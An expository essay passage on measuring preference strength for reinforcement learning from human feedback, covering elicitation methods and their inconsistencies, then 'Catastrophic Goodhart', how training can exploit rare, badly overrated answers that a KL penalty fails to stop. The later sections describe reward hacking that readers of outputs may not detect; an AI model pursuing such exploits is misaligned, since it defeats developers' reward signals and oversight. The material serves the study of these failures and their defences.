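Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, judged importance and sorted the pairs into substance and style. One would expect this pattern if payments direct training towards serious errors and away from polish. But both methods scored close to chance in the first row, and Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for these results. The results also depend heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a much weaker penalty, the payment method ranked 65% of pairs correctly and the choice method 50%. With a stronger penalty, both ranked only 34% correctly. Scores on tests of general knowledge barely differed.

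### Money as a unit of utility

The raters said what they would pay but never paid it. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were broadly similar, but a stated payment has no natural limit, since a rater can type ten million dollars without having to pay it. Minimising squared error gives extreme payments a lot of influence. If 999 raters would pay 1 for similar improvements and one would pay 10,000, the fitted difference is about 11. Dividing each rater's payments by their standard deviation limits the influence of an extreme value among that rater's own payments. If one rater states 999 payments of 1 and one of 10,000, the large payment becomes about 32, but the others shrink to about 0.003.

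Real payments would have a limit, but it would come from the rater's wallet. Suppose a rater has wealth $W$ and values money logarithmically, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed, and suppose an improvement adds $\Delta u$ to the rater's utility. The most the rater would pay is

$$w=W\bigl(1-e^{-\Delta u}\bigr).$$

For small improvements, the payment is nearly proportional to the gain in utility, so Whitfill and Slocum's assumption causes little error when the sums are a few dollars. The assumption fails for large improvements. With 10,000 dollars of wealth, the rater would pay about 6,300 dollars for a utility gain of 1 and about 8,600 for a gain of 2. The rater could never pay more than 10,000, so the payments have an upper limit even if the rater's utility has none. A richer rater with the same values would have a higher limit.

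Whitfill and Slocum's diagram of their method shows payments coming out of "a total fixed budget across all prompts", but their instructions to raters set no such budget, and their conclusion lists a fixed budget as future work. A budget would cap how much a rater could offer for any one improvement and force raters to weigh requests against each other. But the value of a dollar would depend on the task. A rater with $100 could spend $10 on each of ten improvements, or 10 cents on each of 1,000. A rater who had already spent the budget also could not offer anything for an unexpectedly good answer.

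### Inferring strength without asking

Some researchers try to infer the strength of a preference from other traces that raters leave. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use response time, on the theory that people decide faster when they have a strong preference, as well as agreement among raters and stated strength. Because some people are simply quicker than others, their method compares response times only within a group, such as one rater's judgements:

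1. Sort the comparisons in the group from the strongest signal to the weakest. A choice that took 1.2 seconds comes before one that took 2.3 seconds.
2. Add a dummy comparison with a fixed score difference of 0 at the end.
3. Fit the reward model so that its score differences are likely to produce this order.

When a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training. On artificial data with simulated response times, it matched the accuracy of that training while using 61 to 83% as many comparisons.

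Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers to 5,323 requests and four people judged each pair. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four agreed raised performance on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training. It also matched the final Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer comparisons. Using raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Response time performed poorly, perhaps because answering other questions affected the crowdworkers' timing.

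The most successful signal was therefore agreement, which has the same weakness as a high win rate. Four people will agree about an obvious misspelling as readily as about a dangerous dose. The gain on RewardBench 2 is good evidence that agreement helps a model predict which answer people prefer, but that benchmark doesn't test how much they prefer it. The method itself also sets no upper limit on scores, because it uses only the order of the differences, and multiplying every score by a larger number raises the likelihood of a correctly ordered list.

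Kaufmann and colleagues note that, in principle, a complete ranking of differences can determine a cardinal scale except for its zero and unit. This scale might still differ from one built with gambles. A rater could judge the step from a poor answer to a good one to be as large as the step from good to superb, yet refuse to trade the good answer for a 50-50 chance of getting the poor or the superb one.

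### Combining ratings and comparisons

Ratings are quicker and easier to give than comparisons, but they bunch up at the top label, where comparisons can still separate the best answers. Fageot and colleagues combine the two in one model by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary neutral item, whose level the model estimates from the data. They prove that adding, removing or changing one judgement can move the estimated scores by only a limited amount if the answer format is bounded.

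In simulations with 100 items, they first found little benefit from combining the two methods. They then changed the task so that the best items mattered most, and drew the underlying values from a Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed (extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate). A simulated rater first gave items a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then compared those that had done well. Each comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. With the largest budget in one version of the task, a weighted correlation between estimated and true scores rose from about 0.6 with either method alone to over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each method at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well.

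Under this weighting, an item with a true score 10 points higher counted about 22,000 times as much. The correlation also stays the same if all the estimated scores double, so it cannot show whether the method estimates the top scores at the right size. Their size determines whether a gamble on an unlikely, high-scoring outcome is worth taking.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, choose adaptively between ratings and comparisons to pick the best few items from a large pool. Their algorithm can use ratings early to find promising items and comparisons later to rank them. In simulations it beat the few existing alternatives. They measure error as the gap in total utility between the chosen items and the best possible set, so confusing two nearly equal items adds little error.

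They also point out that ratings, unlike comparisons, carry information about the average level of the items. If every answer to a request got worse by the same amount, raters would make the same pairwise choices but give lower ratings. This information is useless for choosing the best few items, and Goldberger and Rudi had to design their algorithm to avoid wasting judgements on it. But it is useful for setting a ceiling, because developers need to estimate where ordinary answers lie before they can decide how much room to leave above them.

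## How far elicited utilities agree across procedures

A ceiling taken from raters' answers is only as reliable as those answers. A rater may answer the same question differently at different times. Two procedures that should measure the same utility, such as the standard gamble and the certainty-equivalent method, may produce different numbers, as may two wordings of one procedure. Hiring more raters averages out random variation but does not remove a systematic gap between procedures.

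### The same question twice

If a rater picks one of two options with probability $q$ each time they see the pair, the chance that they contradict themselves on a repeat is $2q(1-q)$. A rater who picks the better answer 90% of the time will contradict themselves in 18% of repeats, and one who picks at random will do so in half.

Contradictions are more common on some questions than others. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that a comparison is hard when people have to trade one feature off against another. They measure how easy a comparison is by dividing the difference in value between two options by the dissimilarity of their features. In one of their examples, most people can quickly see that a lottery paying $27 with a 25% chance and $3 otherwise beats one paying $20 with a 20% chance and $3.20 otherwise. Comparing the second lottery with a sure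 $9 is harder, even though the first lottery's expected payoff is also $9.

In large sets of repeated choices, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest. They also took longer over hard problems and felt less sure of their answers. The choices involved lotteries, delayed payments and goods with several features, so the figure may differ for chatbot answers. However, people always have to weigh a better outcome against a risk in a standard gamble, so it is likely to be one of the harder kinds of question.

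### Choosing and pricing

The best-known disagreement between procedures arises when people choose between gambles and then price them. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. Each pair of bets contained a "P bet", with a higher chance of winning, and a "$ bet", with a larger prize. The students chose their preferred bet from each pair and later priced every bet separately. The experiments varied whether students gave buying or selling prices, and whether they played the bets for real or earned an hourly wage. Students who had chosen the P bet often put a higher price on the $ bet.

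No utility scale can fit both answers. Suppose the P bet is a 90% chance of $10 and the $ bet is a 30% chance of $30, with nothing otherwise. Let $u(0)=0$ and $u(30)=1$. A student who chooses the P bet reveals that

$$0.9\,u(10)>0.3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u(10)>\tfrac13.$$

If the same student then prices the P bet at $8 and the $ bet at $11, those prices imply $0.9\,u(10)<0.3$, so $u(10)$ is less than a third.

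In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, whether or not the bets favoured the player. The patrons were experienced gamblers playing for real money, so inexperience and a lack of stakes are unlikely to explain the reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize influences them less. Their earlier work had shown that prices depended mostly on payoffs, whereas choices and ratings of a bet's attractiveness depended mostly on probabilities. The general idea, which psychologists call scale compatibility, is that a feature counts for more when it is measured in the same unit as the answer.

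One way to test this idea is to change the unit. Shubatt and Yang reproduced the reversals with prices, but when they asked people to value each lottery by naming a matching probability instead of a matching sum, the overall pattern of reversals disappeared. They attribute the reversals to some lotteries being harder than others to compare with sums of money. Scale compatibility also predicts that changing the unit would matter, so this result is consistent with both explanations. Their measure of comparison difficulty also predicts contradictions in plain choices, which is better evidence for their explanation because people do not answer in any unit when they make those choices.

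### Two measurements of one utility

The answer to a standard gamble is a probability, so economists call it a probability equivalent. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1985) compared the standard gamble with the certainty-equivalent method by using each participant's answer to one question to build the next.

Suppose a participant says that an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $50. The interviewer later offers $50 for sure and asks what chance of $100 would be just as good. A consistent participant must say 50%, even if they treat a 50% chance as if it were 40%, because both answers must satisfy the same equation, $w(0.5)\,u(100)=u(50)$, where $w(0.5)$ is the weight the person gives to a 50% chance. The test can therefore detect inconsistencies that misjudged probabilities cannot explain.

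Hershey and Schoemaker used this design in four experiments, with gains and losses and with the questions in either order. The standard gamble gave systematically higher utilities than the certainty-equivalent method.

Loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, could produce this gap. In the second question the participant has been offered $50, so they may see the gamble as a chance to gain another $50 or lose the $50 they have. If losses count double and utility is otherwise proportional to money, they are indifferent when

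$$p\cdot 50=2(1-p)\cdot 50,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\tfrac23.$$

With loss aversion, the standard gamble gives $50 a utility of 0.67, while the certainty equivalent gives 0.5. The certainty-equivalent question offers no sure sum to lose, so loss aversion doesn't affect it.

Health researchers often compare the standard gamble with the time trade-off and with a rating scale from death to full health. The standard gamble usually gives the highest values and the rating scale the lowest. Part of this difference can arise even if raters make no mistakes. Suppose a person thinks 10 years with an illness are as good as 8 years in full health. The time trade-off divides 8 by 10 and gives the illness a value of 0.8. But if the person values a span of life by the square root of its length, 10 years with the illness are worth $\sqrt{8}/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.89, of 10 years in full health. A standard gamble,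 in which the person chooses between 10 certain years with the illness and a gamble on 10 years in full health or immediate death, would give 0.89. The two procedures agree only if value is proportional to time. Using a rating scale doesn't involve giving up years or accepting a risk, so expected utility theory does not connect its numbers with either of the others.

That defence does not cover disagreement between versions of the standard gamble itself. Several health studies have found that versions that should give identical utilities under expected utility theory give systematically different ones.

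### Weighted probabilities

People may also treat a stated chance as larger or smaller than it is. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that a chance of $p$ counts in a person's decisions as

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, the weight given to each chance equals its stated probability. With their estimate of 0.61 for gains, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.5%, a 50% chance 42%, and a 90% chance 71%.

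This kind of weighting would explain a complaint in *Lottery Equivalents* that conventional methods give different utilities depending on the probabilities in the questions. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount but weights probabilities by this formula. They will value a 10% chance of $100 at about $19 and a 90% chance at about $71. An analyst who uses the unweighted probabilities will give $19 a utility of 0.1 and $71 a utility of 0.9. The person then appears to seek risk at the low end of the scale and avoid it at the high end, although each extra dollar is worth the same to them.

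The trade-off method can test for probability weighting because it measures utility without assuming that people take probabilities at face value. Wakker describes two experiments that used it to measure people's utilities and then worked out the weights they gave to different chances. In both, the weights did not add up as probabilities do. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, for instance, the weights for a 10% chance and a 90% chance add up to only 0.90 instead of 1.

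However, the weights may depend on the question as well as the person. Shubatt and Yang argue that people who find a comparison difficult give answers that are too close to the middle of the available range. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount, and would judge every chance correctly if the comparisons were easy, should value a 5% chance of $100 at $5. If the difficulty pulls their answer up to $15, a 5% chance seems to count as 15%. If they are instead asked what chance of $100 is as good as a sure $5, the correct answer is 5%, but the same pull raises it to 15%, so a 15% chance seems to count as only 5%.

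In one set of experiments, people appeared to overweight small chances and underweight large ones when tested with certainty equivalents, and to do the opposite when tested with probability equivalents. This reversal is a serious problem for anyone who wants to estimate a rater's weights with one procedure and use them to correct answers from another.

### How much noise can explain

Random error can make choices and valuations disagree even if people's preferences are stable. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) works out how large the disagreement can be. For example, suppose a lottery is worth exactly $20 to everyone, and the alternative is a sure $18. Without errors, everyone would choose the lottery. But suppose errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of $2 when people value the lottery and $10 when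 they choose. About 16% of people will value the lottery below $18, which implies that they prefer the sure sum, but about 42% will choose the $18. People will seem much more cautious when choosing, even though their preferences are the same in both tasks.

If errors are equally likely in either direction, a person with stable preferences who picks the safe option less than half the time in one task should also do so in the other. The same is true of a group if preferences are spread symmetrically around their average and are unrelated to the size of the errors. Under these assumptions, rates of 42% and 16% are compatible with stable preferences, but rates of 60% and 40% are not.

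O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this rule to 323 earlier experiments, most of them on preference reversals, and to 424 newer experiments in which the same people made choices and gave valuations.

| Result | Earlier experiments | Newer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option more popular in choices than in valuations | 72% | 80% |
| Rates differ significantly | 67% | 55% |
| Rates fall on opposite sides of one half | 45% | 23% |
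| Rates fall significantly on opposite sides of one half | 20% | 12% |

Choices and valuations disagree in most experiments under the usual test, but between 80 and 90% of experiments are compatible with stable preferences under a test that allows for different amounts of error.

This is weaker support for stable preferences than it sounds, because the rule allows half of all possible pairs of rates. The newer data allow a stricter test because they link each person's choices to their valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and errors are normally distributed, and compared the average preference implied by choices with the average implied by valuations in 84 sets of questions. They found a significant difference in 65 or 69 sets, depending on the estimation method.

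Choices were more cautious than valuations in 54% of sets by one method and 48% by the other. When the options were a sure sum and a lottery, people tended to be more cautious in choices if the lottery had two outcomes and more cautious in valuations if it had three. There was no consistent pattern when both options were lotteries. No single adjustment for caution would therefore make choices and valuations agree.

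Another test covered people who had valued a lottery at almost exactly the sum on offer. Valuations contain errors, and someone who gives an unusually low one probably values the lottery somewhat more than they said. If the sum is below the average valuation, fewer than half of these people should therefore choose it over the lottery, but 55% did.

These failures may come partly from the stricter tests' assumption that preferences and errors are symmetrical, and not only from instability. The median valuation was $2.77 above the average, so the answers were skewed. Noise could account for many of the classic gaps, but probably not for all of the differences in the linked data.

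O'Donoghue and colleagues also estimated the correlation between the preferences behind a person's choices and those behind their valuations. For the middle half of the question sets, the lower bounds on this correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.42. They are lower bounds because errors in either answer weaken the observed relationship. Answers were about twice as variable in choices as in valuations, so if preferences are stable, choices contain more error. RLHF relies mainly on choices, but this result concerns gambles for money and may not apply to comparisons of written answers. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of data.

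### Correcting the answers

An analyst who knows how a rater weights probabilities can calculate utilities with $w(p)$ instead of $p$. In the chatbot example, the rater valued the vague answer as much as a 90% chance of the excellent answer and a 10% chance of the dangerous error, so its utility was 0.90 using $p$. If the rater weights a 90% chance as 71%, its utility is 0.71.

A fuller correction, of the kind that Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001, also allows for loss aversion. Suppose the rater thinks of the vague answer as something they already have, so that the gamble offers a gain of $1-u$ or a loss of $u$. If losses count double, the rater is indifferent when

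$$w(0.9)\,(1-u)=2\,w(0.1)\,u,$$

which gives $u=0.66$.

In the earlier money example, an analyst who knows that losses count double can recover a utility of 0.5 from the standard gamble, and the two methods then agree. But they agree because the correction uses the same loss weighting that created the gap. With real raters, the analyst has to estimate how each person weights probabilities and losses, or use published averages that may fit a particular rater badly.

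Corrected utilities can also conflict with the rater's choices. If the vague answer has a corrected utility of 0.71, a system that maximises expected utility will replace it with a gamble that has an 80% chance of the excellent answer and a 20% chance of the dangerous error. The rater would have refused that gamble, because they wanted at least a 90% chance of the excellent answer. We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the rater misunderstood what an 80% chance means, in which case the correction fixes a mistake, or understood the risk and found it unacceptable, in which case the correction overrules them.

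### Errors at the top of the scale

These problems most affect the utilities that set the ceiling. As before, if a rater would exchange the old best outcome for a chance $p$ of a new one, with the old worst outcome otherwise, the new outcome gets a utility of $1/p$. With weighted probabilities, the utility is $1/w(p)$. The table compares the two.

| Lowest chance the rater accepts | Utility at face value | Utility with $\gamma=0.61$ |
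|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 4,600 |

Weighting lowers the utility of the vague answer by about a fifth, but it lowers the utility of a prize accepted at a chance of one in a million by more than 99%. The corrected figure depends heavily on $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the utility of a prize accepted at a chance of 1 in 100 from 12 to 26, and the utility of one accepted at one in a million from about 1,000 to 16,000.

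The correction reduces very high utilities but doesn't impose a ceiling. The weight $w(p)$ still approaches 0 as $p$ does, so $1/w(p)$ has no upper bound. A rater who would accept any chance, however small, if the prize were good enough still has unbounded utility after the correction.

Comparison difficulty could bias the answers in the opposite direction. If the chance that truly matches the old best outcome is 1%, but difficulty raises the rater's answer to 2%, the uncorrected formula gives a utility of 50 instead of 100. Correcting for overweighting would reduce it further, to about 12. Shubatt and Yang argue that the effect of difficulty fades as a probability approaches 0 or 1, because the comparison becomes obvious. But at the top of the scale, even a very small shift in the answer has a large effect on the utility. The analyst needs to know which distortion is present before deciding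 whether to lower or raise the recorded utility.

Even errors that average out to zero bias the utilities here. Suppose the true answer is 1%, and raters are equally likely to say 0.5% or 1.5%. Their average answer is correct, but the resulting utilities are 200 and 67, which average 133 instead of 100. An equally large error around 90% changes the vague answer's utility by only 0.005 and leaves the average unchanged. Developers can avoid this bias by averaging the probabilities before calculating the utility, but the systematic distortions remain.

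### Changing how raters answer

Developers can try to make raters answer in the way their algorithm assumes, instead of correcting the answers afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). Participants learned how many points the vehicle gained or lost for each event, such as collecting a coin or reaching its destination, and then compared pairs of short routes.

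An algorithm that learns from these comparisons needs an assumption about how people judge a route. The usual assumption is that people prefer the route that has earned more points so far. Another, called regret, is that they prefer the route whose decisions come closer to the best possible play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery, where winning is better than losing when judged by points, but buying the ticket was a mistake when judged by regret, even if it won.

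They tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other. The first displayed the relevant score beside each route, which would rarely be possible in practice because it requires knowing the true points. The second taught participants the rule and let them practise with feedback. The third changed only the question, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The table shows how often choices matched the intended rule.

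| Intervention | Rule | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the score | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teach the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
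| Change the question | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the score and teaching them the rule both had large effects, but people taught to use regret did not follow it any more closely in a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that these participants were tired from learning a complicated rule and then a second game. Participants taught to use regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those taught to count points. There was also less room for improvement, because the control groups already followed regret more often than points.

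Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for points so far. In a version of the game with random events, agreement with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% when the question was about decision-making, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A different question, meant to encourage a third rule, made choices fit regret better. So wording can affect answers, but it may not have the effect designers intend.

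The experiment that displayed the scores had about 40 people in each group, including the control group, while the other experiments had only 9 or 10 per group. The statistical tests treat each judgement as a separate observation, although each person made dozens, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Most of the interventions also helped an algorithm learn a reward that led to nearly optimal play. The main exception was teaching people to count the points scored so far, which made learning worse in the original game even though people followed the rule more closely.

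Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express preferences without changing what they value. Their participants' comments suggest that people can follow a rule without agreeing with it. People taught to judge by points so far rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 7 meant "always agreed", while people taught regret rated theirs at 6.3. In the new game, choices matched the points rule 86% of the time, but the people who had learned it rated their agreement at only 4.8.

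The researchers set the points in the game themselves, so they could check whether an algorithm recovered them. Developers who ask raters about chatbot answers have no known utilities to check against. If they train raters to respond consistently with expected utility, the raters' responses may reflect preferences that confusion had hidden, or only a calculation the raters have learned.

The experiments did not address risk aversion, but the same approach could apply to standard gambles. An interviewer could tell a rater that accepting a 1% chance of a new answer implies a utility of 100, let them revise their choice, and then ask certainty-equivalent questions that the explanation had not covered. If the revised utilities agreed with the answers to those questions, and the rater still endorsed them after a delay, that would be reasonable evidence that the explanation had helped reveal a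 preference. If they agreed only on the type of question the interviewer had explained, the rater had probably just learned the formula.

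## How training exploits rare extreme scores

Training makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not they deserve their scores, so one badly overrated answer can do more harm than many small errors. To limit this harm, developers add the KL penalty, which keeps the trained system close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely if the proxy score has a heavy tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

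They write the proxy score $U$ of an answer as the sum of its true value $V$ and an error $X$. A policy gives each possible answer $y$ a probability, and the KL divergence of a trained policy $\pi$ from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Making a rare answer 100,000 times more likely adds little to this sum if the answer remains rare, because the sum multiplies the logarithm of 100,000 by the answer's new probability, which is still small. The average score multiplies that probability by the full score, so a rare answer with a large enough score can raise the average a lot.

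### A worked example

Suppose that, under the starting policy, the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for every $t$ of at least 1. The average score is then 2, and one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. Now suppose training raises the chance of a score above 10,000 to one in 1,000 and otherwise leaves the relative frequencies of answers alone. This adds at least about $0.001\times10{,}000=10$ to the average score. (The actual gain is about 20, because scores above 10,000 average 20,000 in this distribution.) The KL divergence is

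$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{0.00000001}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.99999999}\approx0.0115-0.0010=0.0105$$

nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. Even if the developers multiply the divergence by a penalty weight $\beta$ of 100, the penalty is only about 1, so the change is well worth making.

A policy trained toward even rarer scores can gain more while incurring a smaller penalty. In the table, training raises the chance of a score above $t$ to $1/\sqrt t$.

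| Threshold $t$ | Chance of exceeding it at the start | Chance after training | Gain in average score, at least about | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 1 in $10^8$ | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.13 |
| $10^8$ | 1 in $10^{16}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0027 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1 in $10^{24}$ | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.00004 |

The gain has no upper limit and the divergence approaches zero, so for any policy and any value of $\beta$, another policy does better under the standard objective. In the last row, 999,999 answers in a million look just like the starting policy's. A companion article, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, points out that someone who reads only the answers could struggle to tell the two policies apart.

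### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens with every heavy-tailed score that has a finite average. For any target average and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. They call a tail heavy if, for every positive $a$, the chance of exceeding $t$, multiplied by $e^{at}$, grows without limit as $t$ increases.

The proof generalises the worked example. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the chance of exceeding $t$ under the starting policy, and raise it to $c/t$. For large $t$, this adds at least about $c$ to the average and costs at most about

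$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence falls to zero as $t$ increases. If the tail is light, such as $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, the logarithm equals $t$ and the KL divergence stays near $c$. Raising the chance of a score above 10,000 to one in 1,000 would then take a KL divergence of about 10 nats, almost 1,000 times as much as before.

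This argument is about distributions of scores, but it also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof multiplies each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, then works out the word-by-word probabilities that give the texts these new probabilities.

If the score $U$ or the true value $V$ has a light tail, a limit on the KL divergence also limits its average, and the gain in that average shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If $V$ has a light tail but the error makes $U$ heavy-tailed, the policies in the table raise the average score without limit while the average true value returns to its starting level. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. It can happen even when the error depends on the true value. If $V$ is heavy-tailed too, a small KL divergence no longer limits its average, which could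 end up anywhere.

These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. If training samples a million answers from the starting policy in the worked example, the chance that any of them scores above 10,000 is only about 1%. A reader of the companion article raised a related objection: training would have to sample the extreme answers before it could favour them, so developers could spot them as outliers. The article replies that future systems may be better at optimising for situations they have not met in training, and may do so in ways developers cannot observe.

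Kwa and colleagues also accept that training could move far from the starting policy and raise the true value along the way. They think failure is more likely if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, a system can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. Once its average score is high, the system loses little and gains a lot by trading some quality for a larger error. They do not prove that real training behaves this way.

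### When errors go with poor answers

Light tails protect true value only under a further condition. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

$$e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

If the error is independent of the true value, the first factor shifts the distribution of $V$ upwards and the second does not affect it. Suppose $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. Training then raises the average true value by $1/\beta$ and the average score by $2/\beta$, so half the increase in score comes from higher true value. Setting $\beta=0.5$ raises the average true value by 2 and the average score by 4, with a KL divergence of 4 nats from the original distribution.

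As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the true value in this example rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues state this result for light-tailed scores in general, but it holds only when the tails are thinner than exponential. If the error has an exponential tail, the objective becomes infinite at a small enough $\beta$ and no best policy exists.

Independence is a strong assumption. In a counterexample from the same paper, true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores an answer exactly if its true value is below −1 or above 1, and otherwise makes an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. But a score of 10 almost always comes from a mediocre answer with an error of about 9, because that error is 4.5 standard deviations from its mean whereas a true value of 10 is 10 standard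 deviations from its own. If developers keep only answers that score above some threshold and keep raising the threshold, the average true value of those answers approaches 1, whereas with independent, normally distributed errors it would rise without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0. But among the answers that the model misjudges, those with a true value near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score, so they come to dominate.)

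Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that training too hard against a reward model eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models whose scores seemed to have light tails, so they suspect that answers get worse because a reward model's errors depend on an answer's true value.

### What a bounded score changes

A limit on each score makes the worked example impossible. The derivation takes two steps. Let $TV$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. To turn one policy into the other, we have to move a share $TV$ of the probability from some answers to others. If all scores lie in a range of width $B$, each unit of probability we move can add at most $B$, so the average score rises by at most $B\cdot TV$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives $TV\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$.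 Together,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{2}}.$$

With $B=1$ and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the gain is at most about 0.07. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a limit of the same square-root form for any score whose tails under the starting policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Bounded scores always meet this condition.

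A policy can come close to the limit of 0.07, but only by changing common answers. Suppose half the starting policy's answers score 1 and the rest score 0. Raising the share that score 1 to 57% takes 0.01 nats and raises the average score by 0.07. If only one answer in 100 million scores 1, the same 0.01 nats can raise the chance of that answer to about one in 1,000, which raises the average by 0.001. With a bounded score, improving common answers is therefore about 70 times as effective as pursuing the rare one, which was the most efficient way to raise the average when the score was unbounded.

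The bound also ensures that, under the best policy, no answer becomes more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it was before training. If $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000, so an answer that started at one in 100 million can rise to at most about one in 4,500. The companion article recommends bounded rewards for this reason, or alternatively a direct limit on the increase in any action's odds. The computer scientist Jessica Taylor used a similar limit in her quantilizers, which choose at random from the actions a proxy rates highly.

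The height of the bound still matters. If developers cap the scores in the worked example at 10,000, the exploit adds about 10 to the average, but if they cap them at 100, it adds about 0.1. The formula is informative only for small departures from the starting policy, because at a departure of 2 nats it allows a gain of $B$, the whole range. Bounding the scores also doesn't make them accurate. If a reward model gives a common type of wrong answer 0.95 and the correct answer 0.9, training on scores between 0 and 1 will favour the wrong one.

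### Capping each answer or the average

Developers must apply the limit to each answer's score before averaging over answers. If they cap only the average, they leave the exploit in place. The two objectives can look alike:

$$\mathbb E\,[\min(U,10)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min(\mathbb E[U],\,10).$$

In the worked example, the first objective starts at 1.9. Raising the chance of an answer scoring above 10,000 to one in 1,000 now adds only 0.008 to it, because each such answer counts as 10.

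The second objective starts at 2, and the same exploit raises it to its maximum of 10. The system then gains nothing by raising the average further, but it can still reduce the KL penalty. It could give answers that score above a million once in 100,000 times, which would keep the average above 10 and reduce the divergence from 0.0105 to 0.00015 nats. Even rarer answers would reduce it further.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that if developers apply a bounded function to the average score, all near-optimal policies have almost the same average true value as the starting policy. Capping the average can therefore be worse than not capping it. Without the cap, improving ordinary answers still raises the reward, but once rare errors have brought the average to the cap, improving ordinary answers only adds to the penalty. Averaging several raters' scores for one answer and then capping the result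 does not cause this problem, because the cap still applies to each answer separately.

### How this differs from the St. Petersburg game

In both the St. Petersburg game and catastrophic Goodhart, very rare outcomes determine the average, and a low enough ceiling on each outcome removes their influence. But a St. Petersburg player cannot change the odds, and the game's expected prize is infinite from the start. In the worked example, the average starts at only 2 and can rise without limit because training changes the odds and the KL penalty is too small to prevent this. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore arises with any heavy tail, whereas Lin's certain loss depended on tickets of infinite expected value.

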